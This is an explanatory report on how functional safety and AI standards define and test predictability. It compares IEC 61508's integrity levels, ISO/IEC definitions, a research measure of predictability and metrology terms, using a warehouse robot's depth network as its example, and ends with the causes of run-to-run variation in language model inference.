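# Predictability of AI outputs in safety standards: definitions, measures and acceptance tests

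## Why do safety standards require predictable behaviour?

In safety engineering, a component is predictable if people can know in advance how it will behave, well enough to let someone's safety depend on it. Engineers have long had to show that the software in burner controls, lift doors and industrial robots is predictable. Their main reference is IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in all industries. The first edition was published in 1998, and the second, from 2010, is still in force.

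The task got harder when developers began building AI components into such systems. An AI component's behaviour comes from a model, usually one learned from data, whereas older software follows rules written by a programmer. AI standards also define predictability, as a property that lets people make reliable assumptions about a system's output, but the definition includes no numerical criterion or test. The main document on how AI fits with the older safety tradition is ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, a technical report from IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reprints it unchanged.

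### Functional safety and the safety function

IEC 61508 defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, and risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a system working correctly. For example, a sensor that cuts power to an overheating motor must act correctly and in time to protect people, whereas insulation on the motor protects them without having to act. In IEC 61508's order of priorities, functional safety comes after inherently safe design and before warnings and instructions to users.

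An annex of TR 5469 gives the example of a warehouse robot whose protective stop depends on a neural network that estimates depth, the distance to whatever is in front of the robot. The robot is the "equipment under control", the standard's term for the machine that could hurt someone. The hazardous event is a collision with a person, and the safe state is standstill. The protective stop is the safety function, which is a function that brings the machine to a safe state, or keeps it there, in respect of a specific hazardous event. An emergency stop requires a person to press a button, whereas a protective stop triggers automatically, so it relies on the distance estimate being right. If the network estimates that a person is four metres away when the true distance is two, the robot brakes late or not at all.

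Engineers use hazard analysis to identify which safety functions are needed. They identify the sources of harm under intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, estimate the risk of each, and compare it with what is tolerable. Where the risk is too high, they add a measure to reduce it and repeat the analysis. The analysis also determines how dependable each safety function must be.

Verification means checking that each piece of the development work (a specification, a design, a module) meets the requirements it started from, and validation means checking that the finished system satisfies its safety requirements. The second term can confuse readers from machine learning, where "validation" usually means checking during training whether the model has converged.

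### Random failures, systematic failures and the four levels

*Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) defines three terms that are often used interchangeably. A fault is an abnormal condition that may reduce a unit's ability to do its job. An error is a discrepancy between a computed value and the true one. A failure occurs when the unit stops providing its function or operates incorrectly. In the warehouse, a wrong distance is an error and a missed stop is a failure. The fault can be harder to find. An engineer can identify a cracked lens or a corrupted memory cell, but a network can misjudge a distance even when neither it nor its hardware has any identifiable damage.

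Engineers classify failures by cause. Random hardware failures result from causes such as wear and heat. Nobody can predict when one will occur, but across thousands of identical relays or memory chips they occur at a fairly steady rate that engineers can measure. A systematic failure is deterministically linked to a certain cause, and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or documentation can remove it. Software bugs fall into this second category. A bug causes the same failure whenever the same conditions occur, and testing a thousand copies yields no failure rate because every copy has the bug. Silmetric's *Systematic Capability for Elements* (2014), a training talk from a functional safety consultancy, concludes that engineers can quantify random failures but not systematic ones.

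The standard nonetheless attaches numbers to safety functions as a whole, through four safety integrity levels (SILs). IEC 61508-1 ties each level to a band of tolerated failure rates, and the measure depends on how often the function has to act. For a low-demand function, which has to act no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown in a chemical plant, the measure is the average probability that it fails dangerously when needed. For a function in high or continuous demand, it is the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour.

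| Level | Low demand: probability of dangerous failure on demand | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A protective stop in a busy warehouse is a high-demand function. At SIL 2, it must fail dangerously less than once in a million hours on average, or about 114 years of continuous running. The standard doesn't set the level for any particular function or require a single method for choosing it, but it does set a lower limit on the failure rate, at the bottom of the SIL 4 range. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the committee draft for a third edition of the software part, explains this limit as the lowest rate that relatively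 complex systems can currently achieve.

The bands leave software in an awkward position. A SIL carries a number, software failures mostly have none, and software now runs a great many safety functions. IEC's draft contains the way round this. It concedes that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", and then allows developers who have met all the requirements of the standard to claim that the safety function achieves its target failure measure. The requirements themselves rest on experience and judgement from industrial practice. (Software with a long record in the field is a partial exception, because its operating hours and known defects can support an actual estimate.)

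A SIL 3 claim for new software is largely a claim about how its developers built it. Such a claim makes sense only if their methods let them predict how the software will behave.

### Predictability as a software property

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508-3, the software part of the standard, includes predictability among its sixteen "desirable safety properties", according to *Can AI Code Be Safe?*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices. Others include correctness, freedom from ambiguity, fault tolerance and timeliness. Repeatability is listed separately, so the committee evidently did not treat it as the same thing as predictability.

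Developers follow the prescribed lifecycle, in which more than 200 requirements contribute to these properties, instead of designing in each property separately. Following it should produce both the properties and the evidence for them. The meaning of each property also depends on the stage of work. For example, a requirements specification is complete if it addresses every safety need that earlier stages allocated to the software. Completeness in module testing means examining the software thoroughly enough to address every requirement in the design.

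Annex C of the 2010 edition links techniques to properties. It is informative, which in the language of standards means guidance with nothing mandatory in it. For software architecture the property appears as "predictability of behaviour" in the 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), a guide for the assessors who check software against the standard. The guide connects several techniques with it:

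- A modular approach. Developers split the program into parts, limit the complexity of the interfaces between them, and write down conditions that must hold before and after each part runs.
- A time-triggered architecture. A clock starts each task at a fixed moment, so the order of events in the outside world cannot change the order of execution.
- Cyclic behaviour with a guaranteed maximum cycle time. The program goes round the same loop and always finishes within a known limit.

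The annex also has a scale for how rigorously a team has applied a technique. R1 means few or no objective acceptance criteria, as with black-box testing based on judgement. R2 means objective criteria that can give a high level of confidence. R3 means systematic reasoning that the property holds, such as a formal proof. The annex recommends R1 for SIL 1 and 2, R2 where available for SIL 3, and the highest rigour available for SIL 4. The 61508 Association rates a time-triggered architecture at R2 or R3, so an engineer can get close to a proof, at least for timing.

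This fairly narrow kind of predictability concerns when code runs, in what order, and which states it can reach. It covers much of what conventional software needs, because a specification already fixes the right output for each input. Validation relies on the same specification. The guide calls for a plan, agreed with an independent assessor before testing starts, that lists the input signals with their sequences and values, the expected output signals, and criteria for timing and tolerance. This process works only if someone can specify the correct outputs in advance. The assessor can be an independent person at SIL 1, an independent department at SIL 2, and an independent organisation at SIL 3 and 4.

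A neural network can have all of the older sort of predictability and still surprise its makers. Annex A of TR 5469 goes through the techniques of IEC 61508-3 one by one and marks both time-triggered architecture and guaranteed cycle times as applicable to AI elements, without reservation. That seems right. A typical network performs the same multiplications for every input, which suits a fixed schedule very well. The warehouse robot's network could deliver a distance every fifty milliseconds for ten years, never once late, and some of the distances could be badly wrong. (The annex does rule out stateless or limited-state design for AI elements. It gives no reason, which is odd, since many networks keep no memory from one input to the next.)

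### Where learned components do not fit

Engineers can assess much of an AI system in the usual way, because the arithmetic libraries, the compiler and the chip are ordinary software and hardware. The parameters, which are the numbers that training produces, are harder to assess. In a neural network they are usually too complex for anyone to understand, analyse and verify, and TR 5469 describes several ways in which normal verification and validation then fail.

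Machine learning models lack a prior specification. Conventional safety software has one before anybody writes code, and engineers can trace each statement in it through the design to a test. For a machine learning model, the choice of training data and the loss function, the formula that scores the model's mistakes during training, serve as the specification instead. The intended behaviour is only implicit, spread across the whole collection of data, so a tester has no individual statements to check. The report's annex gives the example of a system that has to detect all pedestrians on the road. That should clearly include a person in a wheelchair, but someone has to think of that case and of each of the others.

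The same annex gives a counterexample. Two IEC documents, TS 62998-1 and IEC 61496, define person detection in a form that engineers can break down into software functions and trace. For instance, a certain number of pixels or measurement samples must return a value within a specified tolerance, whatever software technology is used. Depth estimation suits this treatment better than "detect all pedestrians" does, because an object has a true distance that someone can measure. It therefore looks feasible to define a correct output for the warehouse robot, but the list of scenes in which the output must be correct remains open-ended. It includes shrink-wrapped pallets, wet floors, low sun through a loading door, and a worker crouching behind a trolley.

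Another problem is that nobody can separate one of the network's behaviours from the rest. In conventional safety software, the hazard analysis yields a list of risks, each with one or more mitigations, and designers normally keep the mitigations from interfering with each other so that testers can check them individually. This modularity is one of the techniques that make behaviour predictable, since a fix in one module leaves a limited amount to check again. A trained network can't be divided this way because it uses the same parameters for every scene. Suppose the robot's developers discover that the network misjudges the distance to people who crouch, and add a few thousand examples to the training data. They can't be certain how the examples changed the model, and they can't test the effect in isolation. The new data may also disturb what the network had learned about wet floors, so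 every earlier test result is open to doubt after retraining.

Test coverage is also less informative for most data-driven AI. Testers of conventional software work from the structure of the problem, as the requirements describe it, and the structure of the program, which correspond to some degree. For example, a requirement about low battery voltage has its own branch in the code, so a test of the requirement exercises that branch. This correspondence makes it meaningful to run 100 per cent of a program's statements or branches, a measure that IEC 61508-3 includes among its testing techniques. Most data-driven AI lacks the correspondence, and TR 5469 rates many existing test techniques as inefficient or ineffective for it. The code of a simple network, for instance, is a short sequence of arithmetic that runs the same way for every sensor reading, so a single input can execute nearly every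 statement while showing the tester very little about how the network will respond to the next input.

A model that keeps learning after installation would make these problems worse, because its behaviour moves away from what the testers examined. The report's example classification scheme therefore allows AI that affects a safety function, even indirectly, to learn only during development. It allows learning in operation only where designers have segregated the AI so that it has no effect on the safety function.

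The missing specification can be partly supplied, at least for outputs that someone can measure, as the person-detection documents show. But better documentation will not restore separability or meaningful coverage, because their loss comes from how neural networks store what they learn.

### IEC 61508 and AI

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 contains very little on AI. The table of architecture techniques in IEC 61508-3 lists "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" with no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1 and the mark NR, "not recommended", from SIL 2 upwards. Quantum Leaps' *QP/C 8.1.3*, the documentation of a commercial software framework, explains that a team may still use an NR technique if it justifies in writing that the technique does not compromise the required safety integrity. The entry concerns AI that corrects faults, which the robot's depth network does not do. Engineers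 often treat the entry as a general warning against AI, but its wording is narrower. According to TR 5469, some other international standards explicitly forbid AI.

A third edition is expected in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page. The final draft of the software part reached IEC for formal approval on 1 June 2026, and voting is due to close on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026).

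The standard does not contain detailed rules on AI. In its summary of changes to Part 1, IEC (2026) says that the scope is clarified by "software technology class" and that outside guidance is referenced. The classes come from TR 5469. Class I is AI that developers can build and review under existing functional safety standards. Class II is AI for which those standards are not sufficient, but engineers can identify extra requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. Class III is AI for which no such methods are known. Deep learning models are more likely to belong in class II or III.

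The draft of Part 1 that the British standards body BSI released for comment applies to class I software on its own, and to class II software when combined with ISO/IEC TS 22440. It mentions class III only in a note, which allows the SIL concept for the hardware that runs such software. The robot's makers therefore need to determine whether they can name methods that bring the depth network into class II.

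The authority of these documents depends on their type. IEC describes all its publications as recommendations for international use, and manufacturers must follow them only where a law, a regulator or a contract requires it.

An international standard such as IEC 61508 contains requirements and has passed a formal vote of national committees. A technical specification, such as TS 22440, also contains requirements, but is used when the subject is still developing or agreement on a full standard is not yet possible. ISO or IEC can publish a publicly available specification quickly to meet an urgent need, with a lower threshold of consensus and a limited life, as with ISO/PAS 8800 on AI in road vehicles. A technical report contains information but no requirements, so a manufacturer cannot comply with or breach TR 5469. If the robot's network counts as class II, the additional requirements on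 it under the draft third edition would come from TS 22440.

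## How do AI standards define predictability?

TR 5469 does not define predictability. It takes its AI vocabulary from ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), which defines predictability as a property of an AI system that "enables reliable assumptions by stakeholders" about the output. ISO/IEC 22989 also has a short clause on predictability among its clauses on trustworthiness, with separate clauses for robustness, reliability, resilience, controllability and explainability. The committee evidently regarded these as different properties.

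Many other documents use the same vocabulary. European standards bodies adopted the text unchanged in June 2023 (BSI, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology*, 2023) and had to withdraw any conflicting national standards by the end of that year. The wording could still change, since a register entry for ISO/IEC (2022) shows a first amendment in development, understood to be on generative AI, and BSI's catalogue lists the ISO/IEC standard as current but under review. Neither entry mentions predictability.

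### Whose assumptions, about which output, and how reliable?

*Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (ISO/IEC TR 24028:2020), a technical report, defines a stakeholder as anyone who can affect a decision or activity, be affected by it, or perceive themselves to be affected by it. For the warehouse robot, that includes the developers, the safety assessor, the warehouse owner and the worker crouching behind a trolley. The robot can be predictable to the developers, who have the training data and test results, but unpredictable to the worker, who has watched it drive past for a few weeks. The definition of predictability doesn't specify whether every stakeholder must be able to make reliable assumptions or only some of them.

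The word "output" is also broad. ISO/IEC 22989 calls an AI system's primary output a "prediction", even when it has nothing to do with the future, and notes that it can lead to recommendations, decisions and actions. The robot's distance estimate is therefore a prediction, and predictability is about what people can expect of the system's predictions. The estimate leads to a decision to brake, and then to braking. It is easier to make assumptions about the braking than about the estimate, because many slightly wrong distances produce the same decision. If a person is two metres away, the robot brakes whether the network returns 1.8 metres or 2.2.

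Assumptions about the same output can also differ in precision. An engineer might reasonably assume that the network's answer for a given scene will be within ten centimetres of the truth, even though nobody can predict that it will be exactly 2.37 metres.

The definition sets no threshold for how reliable an assumption must be. Whether an assumption that holds for 99 per cent of the distances counts as reliable depends on what it is used for. If the engineer's network delivers a distance every fifty milliseconds, it would break such an assumption once every five seconds on average. Most of those errors would be harmless, since there is usually nobody in front of the robot, but the rate is far above the one dangerous failure in a million hours that SIL 2 allows.

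Under the heading of managing expectations, TR 24028 recommends being clear about the range of inputs for which users can expect a reliable output, and about how certain the outputs are. For the robot, a usable assumption might be that, in aisles above a stated light level, the network overestimates the distance to a standing adult by more than ten centimetres in fewer than one frame in ten thousand. This assumption specifies an output, a set of conditions and a rate, none of which the definition in ISO/IEC 22989 requires.

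### Where the wording came from

The phrase "reliable assumptions" seems to have started in privacy engineering, the practice of building privacy protection into systems. NISTIR 8062, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, made predictability an objective for systems that process personal data. A system met the objective if individuals, owners and operators could make reliable assumptions about the data and how the system processed them. ISO/IEC TR 27550, a technical report on privacy engineering, adopted this definition, and the AI committee appears to have adapted it from there. The committee's version has "stakeholders" in place of the three named groups and "output" in place of the personal data and their processing.

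The second replacement changed what it takes to satisfy the definition. The processing of personal data largely follows rules that an organisation sets for itself, such as what it collects, who can see it and when it deletes it. If a hospital tells patients that it deletes certain records after ten years, and then does so, their assumption is reliable because the hospital controls the deletion. The developer of a trained network has no comparable control over each output, so stating that the robot measures distances accurately doesn't ensure that it will. An organisation can largely achieve predictability in the privacy sense by documenting its rules honestly and following them, but predictability of outputs requires evidence about how the model behaves on inputs that nobody has seen yet.

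Privacy and functional safety also differ in what counts as harm, and this difference matters more for safety. In privacy, an unexpected use of someone's data is often itself the harm. In functional safety, a robot's unexpected behavior matters only if it contributes to a harm such as a collision, and a collision is no less harmful when people expected it.

### Predictability as a human ability

TR 24028 is two years older than ISO/IEC 22989 and describes predictability differently. In the Bureau of Indian Standards' identical reprint, *Overview of Trustworthiness in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), predictability is people's ability to work out what an AI system will do next in a particular setting. According to the report, people trust a machine if they can tell what it will do, even if they can't explain why, and lose trust if it behaves unpredictably in familiar situations. The report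 treats predictability as necessary, not just desirable, where people's safety depends on their interaction with the system.

Its main example is traffic. Human drivers judge what the cars around them are about to do quickly and almost unconsciously, from long experience of similar situations. If a self-driving car behaves even slightly differently, those judgements can be wrong and lead to a collision. A collision can also happen when the self-driving car misjudges what a human driver will do.

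The report also suggests ways to measure predictability. Experimenters can give participants a questionnaire that asks them to infer a robot's goals and predict its future actions. They can time how long a person takes to work out what the system intends and react to it, assuming a shorter time means a more predictable system. Or they can track people's gaze, assuming people look more often and for longer at a robot they find unpredictable.

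Of these measures, only the questionnaire checks whether the predictions are right. A worker can react quickly but wrongly, or may stop watching a robot out of habit. TR 24028 warns that highly reliable systems lead people to rely on them too much, so watching less could be a sign of complacency. The measures also cover only movements that people can see. A worker could predict the robot's movements perfectly for a year and still not know that low sun through the loading door can make its depth network place someone two metres too far away.

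The report's other suggestion, which is closer to what a safety assessor would want, is to test the system in many combinations of environmental conditions so that users can learn from the results what to expect. The report doesn't specify how many combinations are enough, and it concedes in its conclusions that quantifiable measures of quality that could support trust in AI "are yet to be established".

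### Deterministic algorithms with unpredictable outputs

TR 5469 uses the word in another way. Under the heading "Non-predictable nature", the Bureau of Indian Standards reprint says that people often call AI outputs non-predictable or probabilistic, although the algorithm is deterministic, meaning the same input always leads to the same output. An earlier clause attributes this apparent unpredictability to the environment, which can be in a huge number of states and keeps changing and expanding. A model that works well in the limited set of states its developers tried may therefore not react properly in all the others.

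If the robot's network is deterministic, it returns the same distance every time an engineer gives it the same stored image. In the warehouse, the camera almost never records the same image again, because the light shifts, a pallet moves, or someone puts on a different jacket. Errors therefore seem random, and the engineer describes them with probabilities. The randomness comes from the sequence of scenes and from what people don't know about the network. TR 5469 calls the result a new type of uncertainty that is beyond the scope of current functional safety assessments.

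This is consistent with ISO/IEC 22989, which defines predictability in terms of people's assumptions rather than the mechanism. But it is misleading to pair "non-predictable" with "probabilistic" as if they meant roughly the same thing. Random hardware failures are also probabilistic, and engineers rely on their measured rates. People can make reliable assumptions about how often a probabilistic output will occur, even if they can't reliably predict the next case.

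Engineers already use statistical assumptions for random hardware failures and for software with a long record in service. TR 5469 discusses extending these assumptions to AI, an approach it describes as relatively novel. Its more immediate remedy is systematic verification and validation, and it treats explainable AI as a future solution.

ISO/IEC 25059, *Quality model for AI systems* (2023), extends a general list of software quality characteristics that developers and buyers use to specify and evaluate products. Predictability is not among the characteristics it adds or modifies, although its introduction says that older work on software quality does not sufficiently address the "data-driven unpredictable nature of AI systems". The additions include robustness, user controllability and intervenability, which is the degree to which an operator can step in to prevent harm.

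The reasoning seems to be that people should at least be able to intervene if nobody can rule out unexpected behaviour. The standard also includes a note on functional correctness, which is the degree to which a product gives correct results with the needed precision. According to the note, AI systems usually do not give correct results in all observed circumstances. A buyer who works from this list can specify a tolerable error rate or a means of intervention, but none of the additions is a heading for predictability.

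### Reliability, robustness, explainability and controllability

TR 24028 defines reliability as the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results". A robot that delivers every pallet on time and undamaged, but takes a different route on each trip, is reliable. It is still unpredictable for a worker who wants to know which aisle it will come down. A robot that misreads distances every afternoon when the sun is low is unreliable, but once the staff have noticed the pattern they can predict it. (Elsewhere TR 24028 explains reliability as giving the same outputs for the same inputs. That leaves out the word "intended", so a network that made an identical mistake on the same image every time would count as reliable.)

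ISO/IEC 25059 defines robustness as the degree to which a system can maintain its functional correctness "under any circumstances", which is different from predictability. Suppose the robot's network fails in every test with steam in the air and passes every test without it. The network isn't robust, but its failures are easy to foresee, so the warehouse manager can keep the robot out of the washing bay. A route planner that finds a way round any obstacle is robust, but its route is unpredictable if nobody can tell beforehand whether it will go left or right.

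The draft standard ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 defines a narrower property called stability, the ability to produce "invariant output under specified perturbations on input". Engineers can test stability directly by choosing perturbations, applying them and checking whether the output changes. However, a network that estimates distance from images would be perfectly stable if it always returned four metres, so stability is only useful alongside some measure of correctness.

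Explainability is the ability of an AI system to express the important factors behind its results in a way people can understand. TR 24028 notes that people can often predict a system they can't explain. Conversely, after an accident, they may be able to explain an error that nobody foresaw. For example, investigators might replay a robot's recorded images and find that a reflection on a wet floor caused an error in its distance estimate, but they still might not know which reflection will cause the next one.

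TR 5469 goes too far when it claims that a high level of explainability protects against unpredictable behaviour, because an explanation does this only if it helps people predict future cases. The same clause acknowledges that a system can give clear and coherent information about its decisions that is inaccurate or incomplete, and that making a system more explainable sometimes makes its decisions worse.

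Controllability depends on whether a person or another external agent can intervene. TR 24028 describes it as giving an operator reliable mechanisms to take over from the system, and ISO/IEC have a separate technical specification for it, TS 8200. A robot that drives erratically is still controllable if it has a stop button, while one that always follows the same painted line at the same speed is predictable even if nobody can intervene.

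In practice, the usefulness of control depends a good deal on predictability. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who doesn't know there is black ice on the road, can't see why the automated car is going so carefully, and takes over on the ice. The controls worked as intended, but the driver didn't understand what the car was doing. Similarly, ISO/IEC 25059 requires that intervention be timely, which is hard to achieve if the operator can't anticipate the problem.

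### Predicting whether the output is right

*Predictable artificial intelligence* (2026), by Zhou, Casares and colleagues, proposes a definition that avoids some of these difficulties by changing what people have to predict. It defines AI predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate key "validity indicators" of present and future AI ecosystems, which are measurable outcomes such as performance and safety. An ecosystem can be as small as one system with one user, or as large as the whole field several years from now. The definition has hardly changed since the paper's 2023 preprint.

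The difference from ISO/IEC 22989 is easiest to see in a self-driving car. Nobody can predict every movement of the steering wheel on a journey, and passengers have no need to. They want to know before setting off whether the car will get them there safely. For systems that generate text or pictures, predicting the output could even defeat the purpose, because users often want something they would not have thought of. Zhou and colleagues therefore ask whether someone could have anticipated a failure beforehand, not whether someone can explain it afterwards. (They also use a phrase very close to the ISO/IEC definition, but with "outcome" where the standard has "output". That small change suits their argument, since the outcome of a journey is safe arrival and the outputs are thousands of steering commands.)

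One of their illustrations has six imaginary self-driving cars that have the same average validity, 62.5 per cent, but fail in different conditions. Car A's performance is a simple function of how winding the road is, car B's is a simple function of fog, and the performance of cars C and D depends on a combination of both. For cars E and F, any pattern is too complicated to describe with simple functions of these two factors. The average hides these differences, but car A's owner can use them by checking on a map how winding a route is before deciding whether to drive.

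The formal version works as follows. For each combination of a task *i*, a system *s* and a user *u*, there is a validity *V*, for example 1 if the car arrives safely and 0 if it does not. A predictor gives a probability for *V* before the system acts. A scoring rule *S* then penalises the predictor according to how far its probability was from what happened. Unpredictability is the lowest average penalty that any predictor from a permitted family *F* can achieve:

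unpredictability = min over predictors in *F* of the average of *S*(predicted probability of *V*, actual *V*)

Suppose a system is right 70 per cent of the time and its failures follow no usable pattern. The best available forecast is then a 0.7 chance of success in every case. The Brier score penalises a forecast by the squared difference between forecast and result, so the average penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If the failures did follow a usable pattern, a predictor that used it would have a lower penalty, and the penalty could fall to zero if the result were certain in every case.

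Like the word "stakeholders" in the standard, the family *F* identifies who or what is making the predictions. It can consist of people or of computer models that forecast the system's errors, and the same system will usually be more predictable for one family than for another. This makes explicit that predictability depends on both the system and the predictor, which ISO/IEC 22989 leaves vague. It also replaces a yes-or-no property with a quantity, although someone still has to decide how small the penalty must be for the system to count as predictable.

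A system can be predictable under the standard's definition but not under the research definition, or the reverse. A depth network that returns four metres for every scene meets the standard's definition because its output never changes, but that output is right only when the person is four metres away. A good translation program can meet the research definition even when no user would have guessed its sentences, because the user is justifiably confident that they will be correct. For a protective stop, the research definition seems closer to what an assessor needs. The assessor doesn't have to know each distance in advance, but does need good grounds to expect that the distances will be accurate enough to stop the robot in time.

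### Is a predictably wrong system predictable?

Suppose the robot's network doubles every distance, so that a person two metres away appears to be four metres away, and the engineers know this. The network is predictable under ISO/IEC 22989's definition, because stakeholders can make a very reliable assumption about its output. It is also predictable under TR 24028's, because workers who know about the fault can infer that the robot will brake late. IEC 61508 implies the same, since it lists correctness and predictability as separate properties of software. Under ISO/IEC 25059, the network would fail on functional correctness, and its predictability would not be considered.

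TR 24028 states that people trust a system if they can infer what it does, but this conflicts with its definition of trust as confidence that a system "will behave as intended". If a robot regularly brakes late, workers can predict its behaviour without trusting it in the defined sense, because nobody intends it to brake late, so predictability is at most one part of trust.

Zhou and colleagues openly accept that a system can be predictable and always wrong. They describe several classifiers that sort complaints into five departments, and score each for validity (how often it picks the right department) and predictability (how well someone can predict whether it is right). A classifier that always picks a wrong department scores 0 for validity and 1 for predictability. A perfect classifier scores 1 for both. They give a predictability of 0.70 to a classifier that always picks the same department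 and is right 15 per cent of the time, and 0.20 to a random one that is right 20 per cent of the time. These two scores are puzzling, because someone who always guessed "wrong" would be correct 85 per cent of the time for the first classifier and 80 per cent for the second. The scores for the always-wrong classifier don't have this problem.

This result is a problem for their claim that developers should give predictability priority over performance, since a useless system can have a perfect score. They therefore look for systems that are "predictably valid", meaning that there is a region of operating conditions in which the average validity is at least ω and the predictor's average penalty is at most σ. Car A has such a region on straight roads, but the always-wrong classifier has none for any useful ω. A safety case for the robot would also need both conditions, because the limit on the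 penalty shows only that people know what to expect, and the limit on validity is needed to show that what they expect is acceptable.

A known fault is much better than an unknown one because engineers can compensate for it. If they know that the network doubles every distance, they can halve its readings or slow the robot until even a late stop is early enough. If nobody has found the fault, the definitions are harder to reconcile. ISO/IEC 22989 requires that the system "enables" reliable assumptions, which could mean that people actually hold such assumptions or only that they could form them with enough testing. The formula used by Zhou and colleagues fits the second reading, because it uses the best predictor in the family, whether or not anyone has built it. By that measure, the network was predictable even before anyone found the fault.

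## Must a predictable system give the same output every time?

A network that doubles every distance is at least consistent, and many people mean "consistent" when they call a machine predictable. The introduction to TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards reprint, comes close to this meaning when it describes the behaviour that testers have examined as "ideally deterministic and repeatable". Both words have exact meanings, and neither means "predictable". The most careful definitions come from measurement science, where laboratories have to explain why two measurements of the same sample differ.

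### Repeatability, reproducibility and determinism

ISO 5725-1 (ISO, 2023) divides the accuracy of measurement methods into trueness and precision. Trueness is how close the average of many results is to the true value. Precision is how close the results are to each other under stated conditions, whatever the true value is. The distance-doubling network could therefore have perfect precision and very poor trueness.

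Precision depends on what stays the same between measurements. Repeatability is precision when one operator measures identical items with the same method and equipment, in the same place and within a short time. Reproducibility is precision when the place, operators and equipment all change. ISO treats the two as extremes, with the least variation under repeatability conditions and the most under reproducibility conditions. For the warehouse robot, an engineer could measure repeatability by running the depth network on one stored image fifty times on one computer. She could measure reproducibility by having colleagues at other sites run the same test on other robots.

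ISO normally expresses both as standard deviations. It also defines a repeatability limit, *r*. Two results obtained under repeatability conditions should differ by no more than *r* with a probability of 95 per cent. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*, then *r* = 1.96 × √2 × *s*, or about 2.77*s*. The √2 is there because the difference between two independent results has twice the variance of one result.

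The *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, the reference dictionary of measurement, comes from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) and has very similar definitions. JCGM adds that a specification should state which conditions changed and which did not. This is good advice for AI, because a "reproducible" output could mean one that survives a move to an identical robot, or one that also survives a different chip and a newer software library. JCGM also allows repeats on "the same or similar objects", while ISO requires identical ones. (The wording may change. A draft of the next edition, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)*, went to ballot on 21 April 2026.)

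A deterministic network run repeatedly on one stored image, from the same internal state, has a repeatability standard deviation of zero. But a thousand identical outputs don't prove that a network is deterministic, because the cause of variation may never have arisen during the test. Determinism doesn't guarantee reproducibility either, since two chips can each give the same answer every time and still differ from each other in the last few digits.

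The result also depends on what counts as the input. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), a standard on formal methods for checking the robustness of neural networks, notes that repeated scans of one patient produce different images because the patient shifts slightly or the lighting changes. As with the robot's camera, repeating the measurement changes the input, so even a deterministic network can give different outputs.

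### Repeatable but unpredictable, and the reverse

Suppose the robot's network returns 2.0 metres for a stored image of a worker every time the engineer runs it. She then makes one pixel slightly brighter, a change nobody would notice, and the network returns 4.1 metres, again every time. Both outputs are repeatable, but the engineer still can't reliably predict the output for the slightly different image that the camera will record when the worker is really there.

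Suppose another procedure uses a laser scanner to measure the distance to the flat front of a pallet. The scanner records 10,000 points, each with an independent error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. To save time, the procedure picks 400 points at random and averages them. The standard deviation of that average is 10/√400 = 0.5 centimetres. The procedure hardly ever returns the same number twice, yet about 99.7 per cent of its answers are within 1.5 centimetres of the true distance.

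The engineer can rely on the random procedure but not on the fixed network, so repeatability is neither sufficient nor necessary for predictability as ISO/IEC 22989 defines it. The laser example holds only if the error distribution stays as she measured it. If shiny film on a pallet shifts every point in the same direction, averaging doesn't remove the shift.

Some AI methods add randomness on purpose. In Monte Carlo dropout, developers run a network several times on the same input, randomly switching off a different part of the network each time, and use the spread of the outputs to estimate how uncertain the network is. ISO/IEC's draft standard 24029-3 treats a low spread as a sign of robustness. A rule that the same input must always give the same output would exclude this method unless developers fixed the random choices in advance.

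Determinism is still useful because it makes evidence easier to collect and check, whether that evidence turns out to be good or bad. After an accident, an investigator can replay the recorded images and recover the distances the robot acted on. If the same input gives a different output after an update, a tester knows that the update caused the change.

### Where run-to-run variation comes from

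Large language models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the most obvious cause of variation in their output is sampling. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so the output should be the same every time. At higher temperatures, engineers can still repeat a run by fixing the seed, the number that starts the random number generator.

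Temperature 0 often doesn't give identical text, partly because of how computers do arithmetic. They store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, which rounds each number to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,230, the answer of 1,234 rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 again changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example in which eight numbers have 102 different sums, depending on the order of addition.

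Rounding makes a sum vary between runs only if the order of addition changes. A common explanation is that parallel hardware changes the order. A graphics processor (GPU) can divide a sum among many cores, and if it adds their contributions in the order the cores finish, the total can change from run to run. Thinking Machines Lab agrees that some operations work this way but argues that generating text with a language model normally involves none of them. As an example, it repeats one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and checks that the answers are identical bit for bit.

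The lab attributes most of the variation to batch size. A server processes requests from different users together in a batch. When the batch is large, each core can compute whole sums by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores, which changes the order of the additions. The lab demonstrated the effect by multiplying one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then in a batch of 2,048 rows. The two results for that row differed by as much as 1,669, in sums whose terms were as large as a million.

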